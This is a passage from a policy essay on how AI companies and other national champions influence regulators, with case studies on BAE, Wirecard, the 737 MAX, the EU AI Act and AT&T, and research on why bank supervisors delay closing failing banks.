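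Win rates are also a poor measure of what a super PAC gains. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, describes a tactic of giving small sums to near-certain winners, which earns goodwill and makes the donors look powerful. A second tactic, which AI super PACs copied from the cryptocurrency industry, is to build a large fund and use it to make an example of a few opponents. If this works, other politicians drop their bills before anyone spends money against them, so the effect would not appear in spending records. But the tactic works only if politicians believe they will lose their seats for opposing the industry. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members of Congress to fear the industry's committees less after November.

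### Influence without lobbying

Lobbyists and donors press officials directly, by asking for something or threatening to support an opponent. Companies also have structural power, which influences officials without any request. The political scientist Charles Lindblom described how it works in "The Market as Prison" (1982). In a market economy, private companies decide how much to invest and how many people to employ. If a government adopts a policy that makes investment less profitable, companies invest less, unemployment rises and voters blame the government. Nobody has to organise this punishment, since each company is only looking after its own profits. Officials learn to expect it and avoid such policies.

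Structural power makes it hard to judge a company's influence from its spending. A company on which the economy depends may hardly need to lobby, so low spending could mean that it has little influence or a great deal. The best evidence is how officials explain their own restraint. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. His veto message also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Newsom had heard from many lobbyists as well, so the veto doesn't distinguish the effect of structural power from that of lobbying.

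Framing AI as a race with China extends Lindblom's mechanism from the economy to national security. An official who believes that military strength depends on a company's progress has a reason to protect the company even if its investment matters little to the economy. Lobbyists can encourage that belief, and once officials hold it, they will hold back from acting against the company without further persuasion.

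However, Lindblom's mechanism depends on voters wanting the investment. On the day of the midterms, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. In those places, a politician who turned away a large investment would probably have gained votes. The federal government's position is different because it has to consider the whole country's growth and defence, and people who reject a data centre in their own county may still want a strong economy.

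### Quiet and noisy politics

Pepper Culpepper, another political scientist, studied when business gets its way by comparing the rules on hostile company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan (*Quiet Politics and Business Power*, 2011). Although these rules affected many jobs, the public rarely paid attention to them, so political parties left them alone. Organised managers usually got the rules they wanted. They relied on expertise that legislators lacked and on legislators' willingness to defer to it, both of which Culpepper considered more important than campaign donations. When an issue became prominent, as executive pay did, politicians had something to gain by opposing managers, and the managers' expertise counted for less.

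If Culpepper is right, AI companies should have been losing political influence in 2026, because Americans had started paying attention. Most Americans said AI was bad for society and opposed more data centres (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). In a Pew Research Center survey, views of data centres had become more negative since January, though many people were still unsure about them (Kennedy, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, 2026). Six in ten Americans would be uncomfortable with one nearby (Pogorelec, *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative*, 2026). Concern about AI's effect on the environment rose in both parties (PBS News, *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, 2026).

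The public's opinions on AI are clearer than how much it cares about the issue. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) found that only 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority. This was more than double the share in December 2025 but still far behind the cost of living and jobs. In a poll at the midterms, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that more people said the same of other issues, including government corruption and the cost of living. Voters given a long list of issues can also easily call each one a major factor.

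Most public attention goes to data centres, which visibly affect water, electricity bills and land. Far fewer people follow disputes over how to test a model or when the government may block its release. If Culpepper is right, the industry will probably lose disputes over building permits but keep much of its influence over the technical rules that determine whether a dangerous model stays online.

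The dispute over state AI laws shows that the industry can do much better when legislators don't have to vote on the record. The industry wanted a moratorium on these laws, but in July 2025, after loud public objections, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. President Trump later issued an executive order against state AI regulation, which needed no vote in Congress. The order was public too, so this isn't a pure case of quiet politics.

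### Does lobbying cause inaction?

Lobbying rose quickly in 2025 and 2026 and Congress passed no strong law on frontier AI, but this doesn't show that lobbying was the cause. Companies lobby hardest when they expect regulation, so high spending may mean that a government is close to acting. POGO reports that the latest rise came as the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more rules. Congress also fails to pass many bills that no rich industry opposes.

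California's experience suggests that industry opposition can weaken regulation even when it doesn't prevent it. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models completely. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it has no shutdown requirement. The industry's campaign probably contributed to the change, although Newsom might have preferred a weaker law anyway.

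The events of June 2026 fit less well with the view that money buys inaction. AI investors and executives had donated heavily to Trump's campaign on the promise that he would leave the technology alone. He still imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models after Amazon's chief executive raised security concerns. His administration then pressed OpenAI to limit the launch of its Sol model to about 20 approved partners. According to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), companies were afraid to push the White House for clear rules in case it retaliated with more controls.

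Lobbying may still have affected how the government acted. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser under President Biden, told Politico that officials had earlier dismissed the risks and so had done no preparatory work and hired no experts. Khan thinks this led to an overreaction and an opaque process. If industry pressure encouraged that neglect, it delayed the government's preparation but did not stop it from intervening. An unprepared government can go from doing too little to doing something drastic because it has no moderate options ready.

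The dispute over chip exports is another test of how much lobbying matters, because companies lobbied on both sides. The Biden administration tightened controls, as Anthropic wanted. Trump's advisers leaned towards Nvidia's view that the world should run on American technology. The companies' arguments stayed much the same while the government changed, so the officials' own outlook seems to have mattered more than who lobbied harder. Companies and funders can influence that outlook through appointments. Transformer notes that Trump's AI adviser Sriram Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz and his science adviser Michael Kratsios from Scale AI, while several of Biden's officials had worked at think tanks close to the AI safety movement. When the industry is divided, officials have more freedom to choose and can find a company that supports whatever they already wanted to do.

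### When companies ask for rules

After the June restrictions, the industry began asking Washington for a formal framework for advanced AI. Anthropic had already supported binding rules. Critics see such requests as attempts at regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of regulation and use it for their own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in his classic 1971 account that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out.

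Leading the Future's backers say that regulation entrenches incumbents, and some AI rules plausibly would. If a law required $20 million of testing for each new model, a company with billions in revenue could easily pay, but a start-up might spend its whole budget on the tests. Large developers also have the staff to advise regulators on which tests to require, and they would naturally recommend the ones they already run. Rules against open-weight models would remove cheap competitors altogether.

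But some incumbents are paying to stop regulation. OpenAI's president has given millions to a network that opposes strict rules, which would be odd if such rules clearly benefited the largest companies. Lawmakers can also write rules that spare small companies, as California did by applying SB 1047 only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A rule like that falls on the leading developers themselves.

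A weak rule can also be a form of capture. Leading the Future is asking for a single national law that overrides stricter state laws, which would reduce the industry's obligations. So we can't infer much about a company's motives from its support for regulation until we know what the regulation requires. One useful test is whether the company would accept a rule, enforced by people it doesn't choose, that could stop its own best model.

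The framework that the industry sought in June would make government decisions more predictable. Paul Lekas, who represents software and AI companies, said they didn't want each launch to depend on improvised procedures and a special licence. The request is reasonable, because companies can't plan around unexplained orders. But the framework could also make a halt less likely. If a model had passed the agreed tests, its developer would have a strong case for keeping it on the market even if officials later came to distrust it. The effect would depend mainly on whether the government kept the right to withdraw approval and who had to prove that a model was safe. Few voters will follow a dispute over such clauses, and Culpepper expects companies to win disputes that voters don't follow.

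## How states have shielded their national champions

Officials may protect a national champion before it lobbies for protection, because they already think of its success as the country's own. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) applies the term "national champion" both to AI laboratories that a government singles out for financial and regulatory support and to those that merely benefit from a general wish to see them grow.

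Ministers who have promoted a company abroad are embarrassed if it turns out to be corrupt or dangerous. They may come to see its critics as hostile to the country, especially if the critics are foreign. The government may also be helping to sell the company's products while investigating it, so a thorough investigation by one department can hurt the sales another is trying to promote.

Jakubeit (2021), in *The Wirecard scandal and the role of Bafin*, uses the term "home-country bias" for a financial regulator's tendency to put national economic interests ahead of its legal duties, such as protecting investors. Unlike regulatory capture, this bias doesn't depend on the company's influence over the regulator. It is more likely when the regulator answers to a minister.

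### Britain drops the BAE inquiry

In July 2004 Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates major fraud and bribery, began to examine whether the defence company BAE Systems had bribed Saudi officials to win contracts for military aircraft. The SFO's director had the legal power to decide independently whether to investigate. Britain had also joined an international convention against bribery, Article 5 of which forbids governments from letting economic interests or relations with another state influence bribery cases.

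But the British government itself sold BAE's aircraft. Many of the disputed payments moved through accounts controlled by officials of the Ministry of Defence's arms-sales office, according to The Register (2008). The ministry's own police worked on the investigation.

*Corner House Research & Campaign Against Arms Trade* (2008), the High Court judgment in a case two campaign groups brought against the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), describes the sequence of events. In October 2005 the SFO ordered BAE to disclose its payments to agents. BAE's lawyers replied that Britain would almost certainly lose its largest export contract in a decade if the inquiry continued. The Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, added warnings about counter-terrorism and the Middle East. The Attorney General, the minister who supervises the SFO, considered these warnings and in January 2006 let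 the inquiry continue.

That summer, the SFO was about to gain access to Swiss bank accounts. Saudi representatives told Prime Minister Tony Blair's chief of staff that if the inquiry continued, Saudi Arabia would not buy British Typhoon fighters and would end its close intelligence and diplomatic cooperation. The Attorney General still refused to give way, and the SFO's assistant director wrote that she saw nothing new in the government's arguments. But the British ambassador to Saudi Arabia then told the SFO's director that "British lives on British streets were at risk". On 8 December, Blair sent the Attorney General a personal appeal. The director ended the inquiry six days later.

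The director said he had given no weight to commercial interests. The High Court ruled in April 2008 that he had acted unlawfully by giving in to a threat without showing that he had no alternative. In July the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously reversed that ruling. Lord Bingham held that the director was entitled to put protecting British lives above the inquiry, and doubted that a responsible official could have decided otherwise, according to the New Law Journal's *R (on the application of Corner House Research and others) v Director* (2008).

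BAE's status as a national champion wasn't enough to stop the inquiry, since the argument about exports failed in January. The argument about security succeeded in December, and the director could not check it. His independence meant little once his decision depended on facts that only the government could supply. The government also wanted the Typhoon contract, and Blair's appeal mentioned the difficulty for those negotiations even though it acknowledged Article 5.

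Britain's protection of BAE also did not stop the United States from prosecuting the company. In 2010 BAE pleaded guilty there to a conspiracy that included false statements about its anti-bribery programme, and a court fined it $400 million, according to the GSA Office of Inspector General. The American case covered payments into a Swiss account, and BAE knew that part of the money would probably reach a Saudi official, according to the Stanford FCPA Clearinghouse. In Britain, BAE settled for £30 million over accounting records in Tanzania, A&O Shearman reports.

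### Germany sides with Wirecard

Wirecard, a payments company based near Munich, was Europe's largest financial technology firm, and many Germans saw it as a national champion, according to Marketplace's *The collapse of tech giant Wirecard triggers national angst in Germany* (2020). Much of its Asian business seems to have been invented. Critics had questioned its accounts since 2008. In 2016 a whistle-blower took evidence to FREP, the private body that examined German companies' accounts, but FREP seems not to have followed it up.

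On 30 January 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that a Wirecard accountant in Singapore had used forged contracts. Within about two weeks the shares had lost 40% of their value. On 15 February BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, asked the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel to examine Wirecard's accounts. On 18 February it banned new short positions in Wirecard (bets that the share price would fall) for two months. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two *Financial Times* journalists and several short-sellers, accusing them of market manipulation. By then, Singapore's police had raided Wirecard's offices there.

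BaFin's *General Administrative Act of the Federal Financial Supervisory Authority* (2019), which imposed the short-selling ban, cited Wirecard's "importance for the economy" and noted that many of the short positions came from abroad. Jakubeit quotes an earlier BaFin memo that described suspicious traders in Wirecard shares as mainly Israeli and British. Germany's central bank had told BaFin that financial stability didn't require a ban. The Frankfurt exchange's surveillance unit had reviewed more than half of the trading and found no clear evidence of wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg's *Wirecard Regulator Pursued Critics After a Probe Found Nothing* (2021). BaFin replied that it had seen more trading data than the exchange.

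BaFin had little power over Wirecard's parent company. It supervised the group's bank, but the parent didn't count as a financial holding company, so BaFin had to let FREP examine the parent's accounts first. FREP had 15 employees and put one investigator on the case. It finished in July 2020, 17 months after BaFin's request. By then Wirecard had admitted that €1.9 billion in cash probably did not exist and had filed for insolvency. BaFin's weak powers explain why the examination was so slow, but not why BaFin took less than three weeks to restrict trading against the company.

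BaFin's conduct has possible explanations other than favouritism. Munich prosecutors had passed on a claim from Wirecard, apparently invented, that journalists were blackmailing it. They had also recently concluded that short-sellers manipulated its shares in 2016. The EU's markets authority approved the ban too, and German patriotism is unlikely to explain its decision. Jakubeit still thinks home-country bias explains BaFin's conduct better, because BaFin took Wirecard's side so quickly and depended on the finance ministry, which controlled its directors' contracts and received reports before some of its main steps. But he found little evidence of regulatory capture and doesn't claim that BaFin's managers deliberately protected the company.

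Bruegel's *The Wirecard debacle calls for a rethink of EU, not just German* quotes a left-wing member of parliament who described Wirecard as a "delicate homegrown plant that needed to be protected". The protection also harmed German investors who took the ban on short-selling Wirecard's shares as a sign that the company was innocent, and kept shares that became almost worthless.

### The United States grounds the 737 MAX

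The Federal Aviation Administration certifies American aircraft and can ground them immediately. Until 1996 it also had a legal duty to promote aviation, which Congress removed after a fatal crash. Even after that, the agency relied on Boeing's employees to do much of the certification of Boeing's aircraft.

Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the 737 MAX without simulator training, which costs airlines money. In 2015 the manager of an FAA office in Seattle objected because several new systems seemed to need simulator training. In March 2016 Boeing gave software called MCAS much more control over the aircraft, and the office did not learn of the change. In August the FAA accepted training without a simulator. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff, quotes a Boeing pilot who later promised to "go face to face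 with any regulator" who demanded simulators. The committee also found that FAA managers overruled their own experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020).

In October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, after its MCAS software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA sent airlines instructions for pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

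China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after one crashed in Ethiopia, and the European Union followed on 12 March. That same day, the US Federal Aviation Administration said it had found no basis for grounding the aircraft. It grounded the MAX on 13 March, citing satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

A three-day delay is weak evidence of shielding. The FAA could reasonably argue that it was waiting for data, and the foreign regulators had biases too, since China was developing a competing airliner and Europe is home to Airbus. The four and a half months between the first crash and the grounding are harder to defend, because the FAA had its own estimate of the danger for most of that time. The committee concluded that Boeing and the FAA had "gambled with the public's safety" after the first crash, as Good Morning America reported.

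Boeing's status did not always make the FAA slow to act. In January 2013 it grounded the 787 nine days after a battery fire in Boston, although nobody had died. The 787's batteries had visibly burned, whereas after the first 737 MAX crash in 2018, Boeing could argue that pilots who followed the right procedure would be safe.

### France and Germany resist rules on AI models

Europe's main example from AI is the 2023 negotiation of the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed this and proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, initially without penalties. With one more country, they would have had enough votes to block the Act.

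France had Mistral, a Paris company founded that spring, and Germany had Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg. Both lobbied against strict rules. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, advised Mistral and held shares in it. He warned that the law could kill the company. Aleph Alpha announced more than $500 million in funding the same month, and Germany's economy minister publicly celebrated the funding. Italy had no comparable company, so its position must have had other causes, such as a general dislike of regulation.

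There was little evidence of serious harm from such models in 2023, and the governments were resisting a new law rather than failing to use an existing one, so this wasn't reluctance in the strict sense. But Mistral was only a few months old, which suggests that governments can treat a company as a champion long before the economy depends on it.

The resistance lasted about a month, until negotiators agreed on binding rules in December. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and summarise their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a level that very few models had reached at the time. Developers of open models are exempt from some of the lighter duties. The rules took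 effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

France and Germany failed to keep binding rules out of the EU AI Act, though the final version was probably easier on their companies than the Parliament's version. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which embarrassed politicians who had defended it as an alternative to American companies. Later that year, Aleph Alpha stopped trying to compete with the largest models. France kept supporting Mistral. Frazier describes how French officials used the Paris AI summit in February 2025 to promote it, while President Macron promised investors that the EU would "simplify" its rules.

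### The break-up of AT&T

The United States broke up AT&T even though the Defense Department objected. In the 1970s AT&T had about a million employees and ran most of the country's telephone service, which the armed forces also used. In November 1974 the Justice Department sued the company under antitrust law, which forbids companies to abuse a monopoly, and accused it of using its control of local lines to keep competitors out of the markets for long-distance calls and telephone equipment.

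The government's antitrust case against AT&T had reached trial by 1981, when Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, urged the Justice Department to drop it. He argued that the country needed a single integrated network for wartime communications. The Commerce Department also wanted the case dropped. But the attorney general, a former director of an AT&T subsidiary, had withdrawn from the case, as had his deputy, so the decision fell to William Baxter, a law professor who ran the antitrust division. Baxter was convinced that AT&T should be broken up. He promised to litigate "to the eyeballs", and President Reagan did not overrule him.

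In September 1981 the judge, Harold Greene, refused to dismiss the case and said the government's evidence showed that AT&T had broken the law in several ways. AT&T settled in January 1982 and two years later gave up its 22 local telephone companies, which became seven regional ones. The settlement required the regional companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies, which met part of the Pentagon's objection.

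An earlier case against AT&T left the company whole. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate it from Western Electric, which made its equipment. The Defense Department objected then as well, and the government settled in 1956, requiring AT&T to license its patents and stay out of most other businesses. A congressional subcommittee later found that AT&T had helped write the Defense Department's letter to the attorney general.

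AT&T won with the Pentagon's help in 1956 but lost in 1982 even though the Pentagon still supported it. One difference was that the attorney general who controlled the case in the 1950s wanted to be rid of it, while the official who controlled it in 1981 had no ties to the company and no responsibility for defence. By then the case had also gone to public trial, so dropping it would have meant abandoning evidence that a judge had already heard. AT&T also now had American competitors, such as MCI, that wanted it broken up, so an official who acted against the company could claim to be helping American business.

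The AT&T settlement also required the government to give up less than a shutdown would have. The telephones kept working, and no rival state was in a position to take the lead in the meantime. AT&T even gained permission to enter the computer business. An order to stop a leading AI model, by contrast, would remove a service that the military and other customers wanted to keep.

The AT&T case took more than nine years from lawsuit to break-up, far too slow for dealing with a dangerous model. China moved against Alibaba and its affiliate Ant within weeks in 2020, but it did so without an independent court like the one that helped protect the AT&T case from cabinet members.

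### Shielding that stays hidden

These cases show how shielding works, but not how common it is. The Saudi threat became public largely because campaigners sued. Wirecard's auditor discovered that money was missing when it finally checked with the banks, and the warnings about Boeing got wide attention only after hundreds of people had died. The public learned the details of Britain's appeals to American officials on behalf of the bank HSBC only years later.

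The BAE inquiry could easily have ended with much less notice. The Attorney General doubted that prosecutors could prove bribery. According to the legal blog Head of Legal, Baroness Hale, a judge in the House of Lords, observed that a lesser director might have taken "the easy way out" by agreeing with him. Outsiders would then have thought that prosecutors had sensibly dropped a weak case.

Suppose a government acts against its champions in ten cases and shields them in another ten. If all the actions become public but only two of the shielded cases do, the government will appear to act 83% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. Public cases can also make shielding look more common than it is, because journalists and scholars study scandals more than routine enforcement. For example, far fewer people remember the grounding of the 787 than that of the 737 MAX.

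A better test is to compare how home and foreign authorities treat the same company. The United States punished BAE more severely than Britain did, Singapore's police raided Wirecard while Germany's BaFin was preparing to protect it, and China and Europe grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. Such a gap gives outsiders a reason to ask the home regulator for its evidence, though it doesn't prove shielding, because foreign authorities may have their own reasons to be harsh. The same comparison is possible for AI models sold in several countries, but it is less useful for a model still in training, which foreign regulators may not know about and usually can't stop.

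## Why bank supervisors put off closing large banks

Bank supervision is much better documented than governments' shielding of national champions. Supervisors examine banks on a schedule, grade them and announce closures, so economists can compare failing banks that supervisors closed with similar ones they left open.

Supervisors also have clear legal authority to close a bank. An ordinary company goes bankrupt when its creditors will no longer wait for payment, but an insolvent bank (one that owes more than it owns) can keep going by using new deposits to pay off old ones. Depositors with government insurance have little reason to withdraw their money. Such a bank usually closes only when a supervisor withdraws its licence or takes it over. Leaving it open is called forbearance.

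### Time inconsistency

A policy is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan beforehand but no longer looks best when the time comes to carry it out. The threat to close a failing bank is a standard example.

Suppose a bank's owners can make safe loans or risky ones. They make risky loans, which go bad and leave the bank insolvent. Closing the bank at once would cost the public 10. If the supervisor leaves it open, it has an even chance of recovering at no public cost. Otherwise its losses grow, and closing it later costs 16. Waiting therefore costs 8 on average, so a supervisor who considers only the choices left at that point will wait. The owners made the risky loans because they could predict this: they would keep the profits if the loans paid off and expected lenient treatment if they didn't. If they had been certain that the supervisor would close the bank at once if it became insolvent,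 they would have made safe loans and the public would have paid nothing.

A supervisor may be tempted to wait even when waiting costs more than closing the bank now. If the later closure would cost 24, waiting costs 12 on average. But a supervisor who expects to have left the job by then, and gives future losses only half their weight, will count the 12 as 6 and still wait.

*A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure* (Mailath and Mester, 1994) models closure as a game between a bank and a regulator who can't make a binding promise. The threat of closure restrains the bank only if the regulator would still want to close it after the bank has taken the risk. *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* (Chari and Kehoe, 2013) shows that even a well-meaning government will be tempted to rescue distressed firms of any kind, not just banks, even though the prospect of a costly bankruptcy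 gives managers a reason to do well.

A supervisor may also have a reason to hide a bank's weakness. *Information Management by Bank Regulators* (Shapiro and Skeie, 2012) models a supervisor who knows which banks are weak when depositors don't. Suppose a weak bank's assets would sell for 1 today. They will be worth 1.2 if the economy does well, which has a 70% chance, and 0.5 otherwise. An insolvency costs society a further 0.3. Closing the bank now leaves 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Leaving it open has a higher expected value, 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.9, because the insolvency may never happen.

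Forbearance is better with these numbers, but it works only while depositors don't rush to withdraw. Depositors who have been promised 1.05 for leaving their money in will do so as long as they think the bank is at least 70% likely to be sound. Once their confidence falls below that, a supervisor without money for a rescue closes the weak bank and puts some capital into a sound one to prove that it is sound. A supervisor who can raise money cheaply doesn't need to hide anything and recapitalises the weak bank.

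Kocherlakota and Shim (2005), in *Forbearance and prompt corrective action*, found that forbearance can be the best policy when a collapse in the value of borrowers' collateral is unlikely, while prompt closure is better when a collapse is likely. Schilling (2017), in *Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution*, shows that strictness can also backfire, because depositors may run sooner to get out first if a regulator promises to step in after fewer withdrawals. Delay alone therefore doesn't show that supervisors did wrong. It matters whether they delayed for reasons unrelated to the bank's prospects, such as an approaching election.

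### Too many to fail

A single failing bank is fairly easy to close because healthy banks can buy its loans and branches. When many banks are failing, few others have the money to buy them, and buyers outside the industry pay less because they can't manage the assets as well. The economists Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer argued in 2007 that a government will then prefer to rescue banks. They called this problem "too many to fail", and it can arise even when no single bank is large. It also gives banks a reason to take the same risks as their competitors, since a bank is more likely to be rescued if others fail at the same time.

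A government might instead act faster when the whole banking system is weak, to stop the trouble spreading. Brown and Dinç, in *Too Many to Fail?*, tested this on the ten largest banks in each of 21 emerging markets from 1994 to 2000. Of the 164 that were privately owned, governments took over or closed 40. They estimated the chance that a government would act against a bank in a given year, allowing for the bank's capital and income, the state of the economy and the possibility that another bank would buy it first.

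Governments were less likely to act when a country's other banks were short of capital. The rate of takeovers and closures was about 15 to 40% higher in a strong banking system (75th percentile) than in a weak one (25th percentile). The difference was larger for bigger banks and for governments with large budget deficits, which suggests that some governments waited because they couldn't afford to act. Brown and Dinç found no sign that loans between banks explained the delay, but they had only annual figures, and these loans often last a single night. They also couldn't observe less visible help such as emergency lending, so some governments that appeared to do nothing may have been providing substantial help.

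*Let the Worst One Fail* proposes a way around the commitment problem. A government that can't credibly threaten to close every weak bank can still promise to support the best performers and close or merge the worst. Every bank then has a reason to avoid being among the worst, and the government never has to carry out a threat against the whole industry.

### Elections

Election dates usually have nothing to do with a particular bank's health, so if closures become less common before a vote and more common after it, politics is a likely cause. Brown and Dinç (2005), in *The Politics of Bank Failures*, found that governments in the same 21 countries were much less likely to take over a failing bank before an election than after one. The banks they eventually took over had been losing 1.9% of their assets a year, probably for some time.

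The United States shows a similar pattern. In *Elections, Political Competition and Bank Failure*, Liu and Ngo (2013) used differences in when states elect governors to estimate that a bank was about 45% less likely to fail in the year before an election. The raw counts differ much less, with 941 failures in the twelve months before these elections and 963 in the twelve months after. But those counts include federally chartered banks, which governors don't control, and aren't adjusted for banking crises or the banks' finances, so the 45% estimate depends on the statistical adjustments.

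The fall was more than twice as large where the governor's party controlled both houses of the state legislature. Liu and Ngo found no clear effect of how close the election was. Politicians seem to have delayed closures when they had the power to, whether or not they badly needed the votes.

An older change in the law gives better evidence about cause. In the early twentieth century, many American states moved decisions about failed banks from judges to officials whom the governor could dismiss. *Independent Regulators and Financial Stability* (Del Angel and Richardson, 2022) compares bank closures before and after the change, using quarterly records from 1902 to 1929. Once governors controlled the officials, closures fell during governors' election campaigns. In about a third of those campaigns, officials stopped closing banks entirely, even though they could have closed some. Closures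 did not fall in states where judges still decided, or among nationally chartered banks. The delays also did some good in the short run, since business bankruptcies dropped to about three-quarters of their usual rate.

Elections can discourage rescues as well as closures. In Germany, either a county politician or a state-level association can deal with a troubled savings bank. Bian, Haselmann and colleagues (2020) found in *The Political Economy of Decentralization* that county politicians were 30% less likely to rescue a bank in the year before an election. Politicians may want to avoid drawing attention to a failing bank, whether by rescuing it or closing it.

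The results for Russia are less clear. Fungáčová, Karas and colleagues (2022), in *The politics of bank failures in Russia*, studied more than 700 failures and found that fewer banks failed in the year before presidential elections. If politics was the reason, the drop should have been larger for banks whose failure would have hurt the government more politically, but it was no larger for those banks.

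### What supervisors acted as if closure cost them

Supervisors rarely explain why they left a bank open, so Kang, Lowery and Wardlaw (2015), in *The Costs of Closing Failed Banks*, inferred their reasons from their decisions. They modelled a supervisor who can close a troubled bank today or keep it open and decide again later. If supervisors repeatedly left a certain kind of bank open even though closing it would have saved the insurance fund money, they must have had some other reason not to close it. The method measures how strong that reluctance was, but it can't show whether it came from concern for a town's economy or for the supervisor's own career.

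Between 1986 and 1992, American supervisors behaved as if closing the largest and the smallest banks was especially costly. They gave too much weight to immediate costs over later ones, and may have responded to political pressure. These biases had disappeared by 2008–2012, according to *Study delves into regulators' decision-making in bank closures* (2015), a summary from the University of Texas at Dallas. Wardlaw, one of the researchers, credits regulators' efforts to correct their own mistakes. Congress had also passed rules in 1991 that force supervisors to act early.

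The improvement was incomplete. In January 2009 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits, tried to seize AmTrust, a savings bank in Cleveland. Liu and Ngo describe how a congressman and the city's mayor persuaded the Treasury and the White House to block the seizure. The FDIC seized AmTrust 11 months later, at a cost of $2 billion. The government also rescued Citigroup and other giants in 2008 instead of closing them, so a study of closures offers little evidence on whether supervisors had become willing to close the very largest banks.

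Depositors with more than the insured limit used to lose money when a bank failed, but Ohlrogge (2025), in *Why Have Uninsured Depositors Become De Facto Insured?*, shows that the authorities have nearly always protected them since 2008. He estimates that the cost of dealing with failed banks rose by at least $45 billion over the same period, and that only $4 billion of the increase went to those depositors.

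How strict a supervisor is also depends on whether it is a state or federal agency. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal supervisors have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a timetable that doesn't depend on a bank's condition. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation to compare how the two grade the same bank under the same rules. Grades run from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble). From 1996 to 2010, federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who sometimes reversed a federal downgrade at the next examination.

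Agarwal and colleagues found that state supervisors were most lenient when the local economy was weak. Local unemployment explained more of the leniency than any other factor they examined, though smaller budgets and less skilled staff also contributed. The researchers found no evidence that supervisors were lenient in the hope of a job at a bank. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and those failures were costlier. Most of the banks in the sample were small and began with good ratings, so the results show how local ties affect supervisors' judgement but not how supervisors treat very large banks.

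Federal supervisors can be lenient as well. Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, failed in 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, examiners had spent more than 100,000 hours on the bank in three years and still rated it "fundamentally sound" until six days before it collapsed. A congressional investigation blamed the delay partly on disputes between the federal Office of Thrift Supervision, which was the bank's main supervisor, and the FDIC.

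### The savings-and-loan crisis

The most expensive American case of forbearance involved savings-and-loan associations, or thrifts, which used short-term deposits to fund long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates rose above 15% in 1981, thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned on old mortgages, and much of the industry was insolvent if its mortgages were valued at market prices.

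Supervisors left most of these thrifts open. They lowered the capital a thrift had to hold from 5% of its assets to 3%, and changed the accounting rules so that weak thrifts looked healthier. Congress let thrifts make riskier loans, hoping they would grow out of trouble. This gave the owners of an insolvent thrift a reason to gamble, because they would keep any winnings and the insurance fund would cover the losses.

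Paying off depositors at the failed thrifts in 1983 would have cost around $25 billion, but the thrifts' insurance fund held only about $6 billion. Supervisors therefore lacked some of the means to act, as well as the will. Congress could have supplied the money, but the thrift lobby opposed a large recapitalisation, and in 1986 the House majority leader, Jim Wright, held up a funding bill while he pressed supervisors to go easier on thrift owners in Texas.

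Politicians also intervened for individual thrifts. In 1987 five senators met supervisors who were investigating Lincoln Savings, a thrift controlled by the property developer Charles Keating. According to Liu and Ngo, Keating had given the five $1.3 million in political contributions. That May, the examiners in San Francisco recommended seizing Lincoln. Their superiors in Washington took the case from them, and the government did not seize Lincoln until April 1989. Its failure cost the government more than $3 billion. The Senate's ethics committee later found that three of the senators had improperly interfered.

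Congress finally paid for a clean-up in 1989. Economists at the FDIC later put the cost of the whole crisis at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion. Some of the increase since 1983 came from a collapse in Texas property prices, which ruined many thrifts that had been solvent. But the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 1991 that delay had roughly doubled the cost.

### HSBC and the fear of prosecution

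In 2012, the US Justice Department had to decide whether to prosecute HSBC, one of the largest banks in the world. The bank was in no danger of running out of money, but American investigators had found that Mexican and Colombian drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through it and that it had broken US sanctions.

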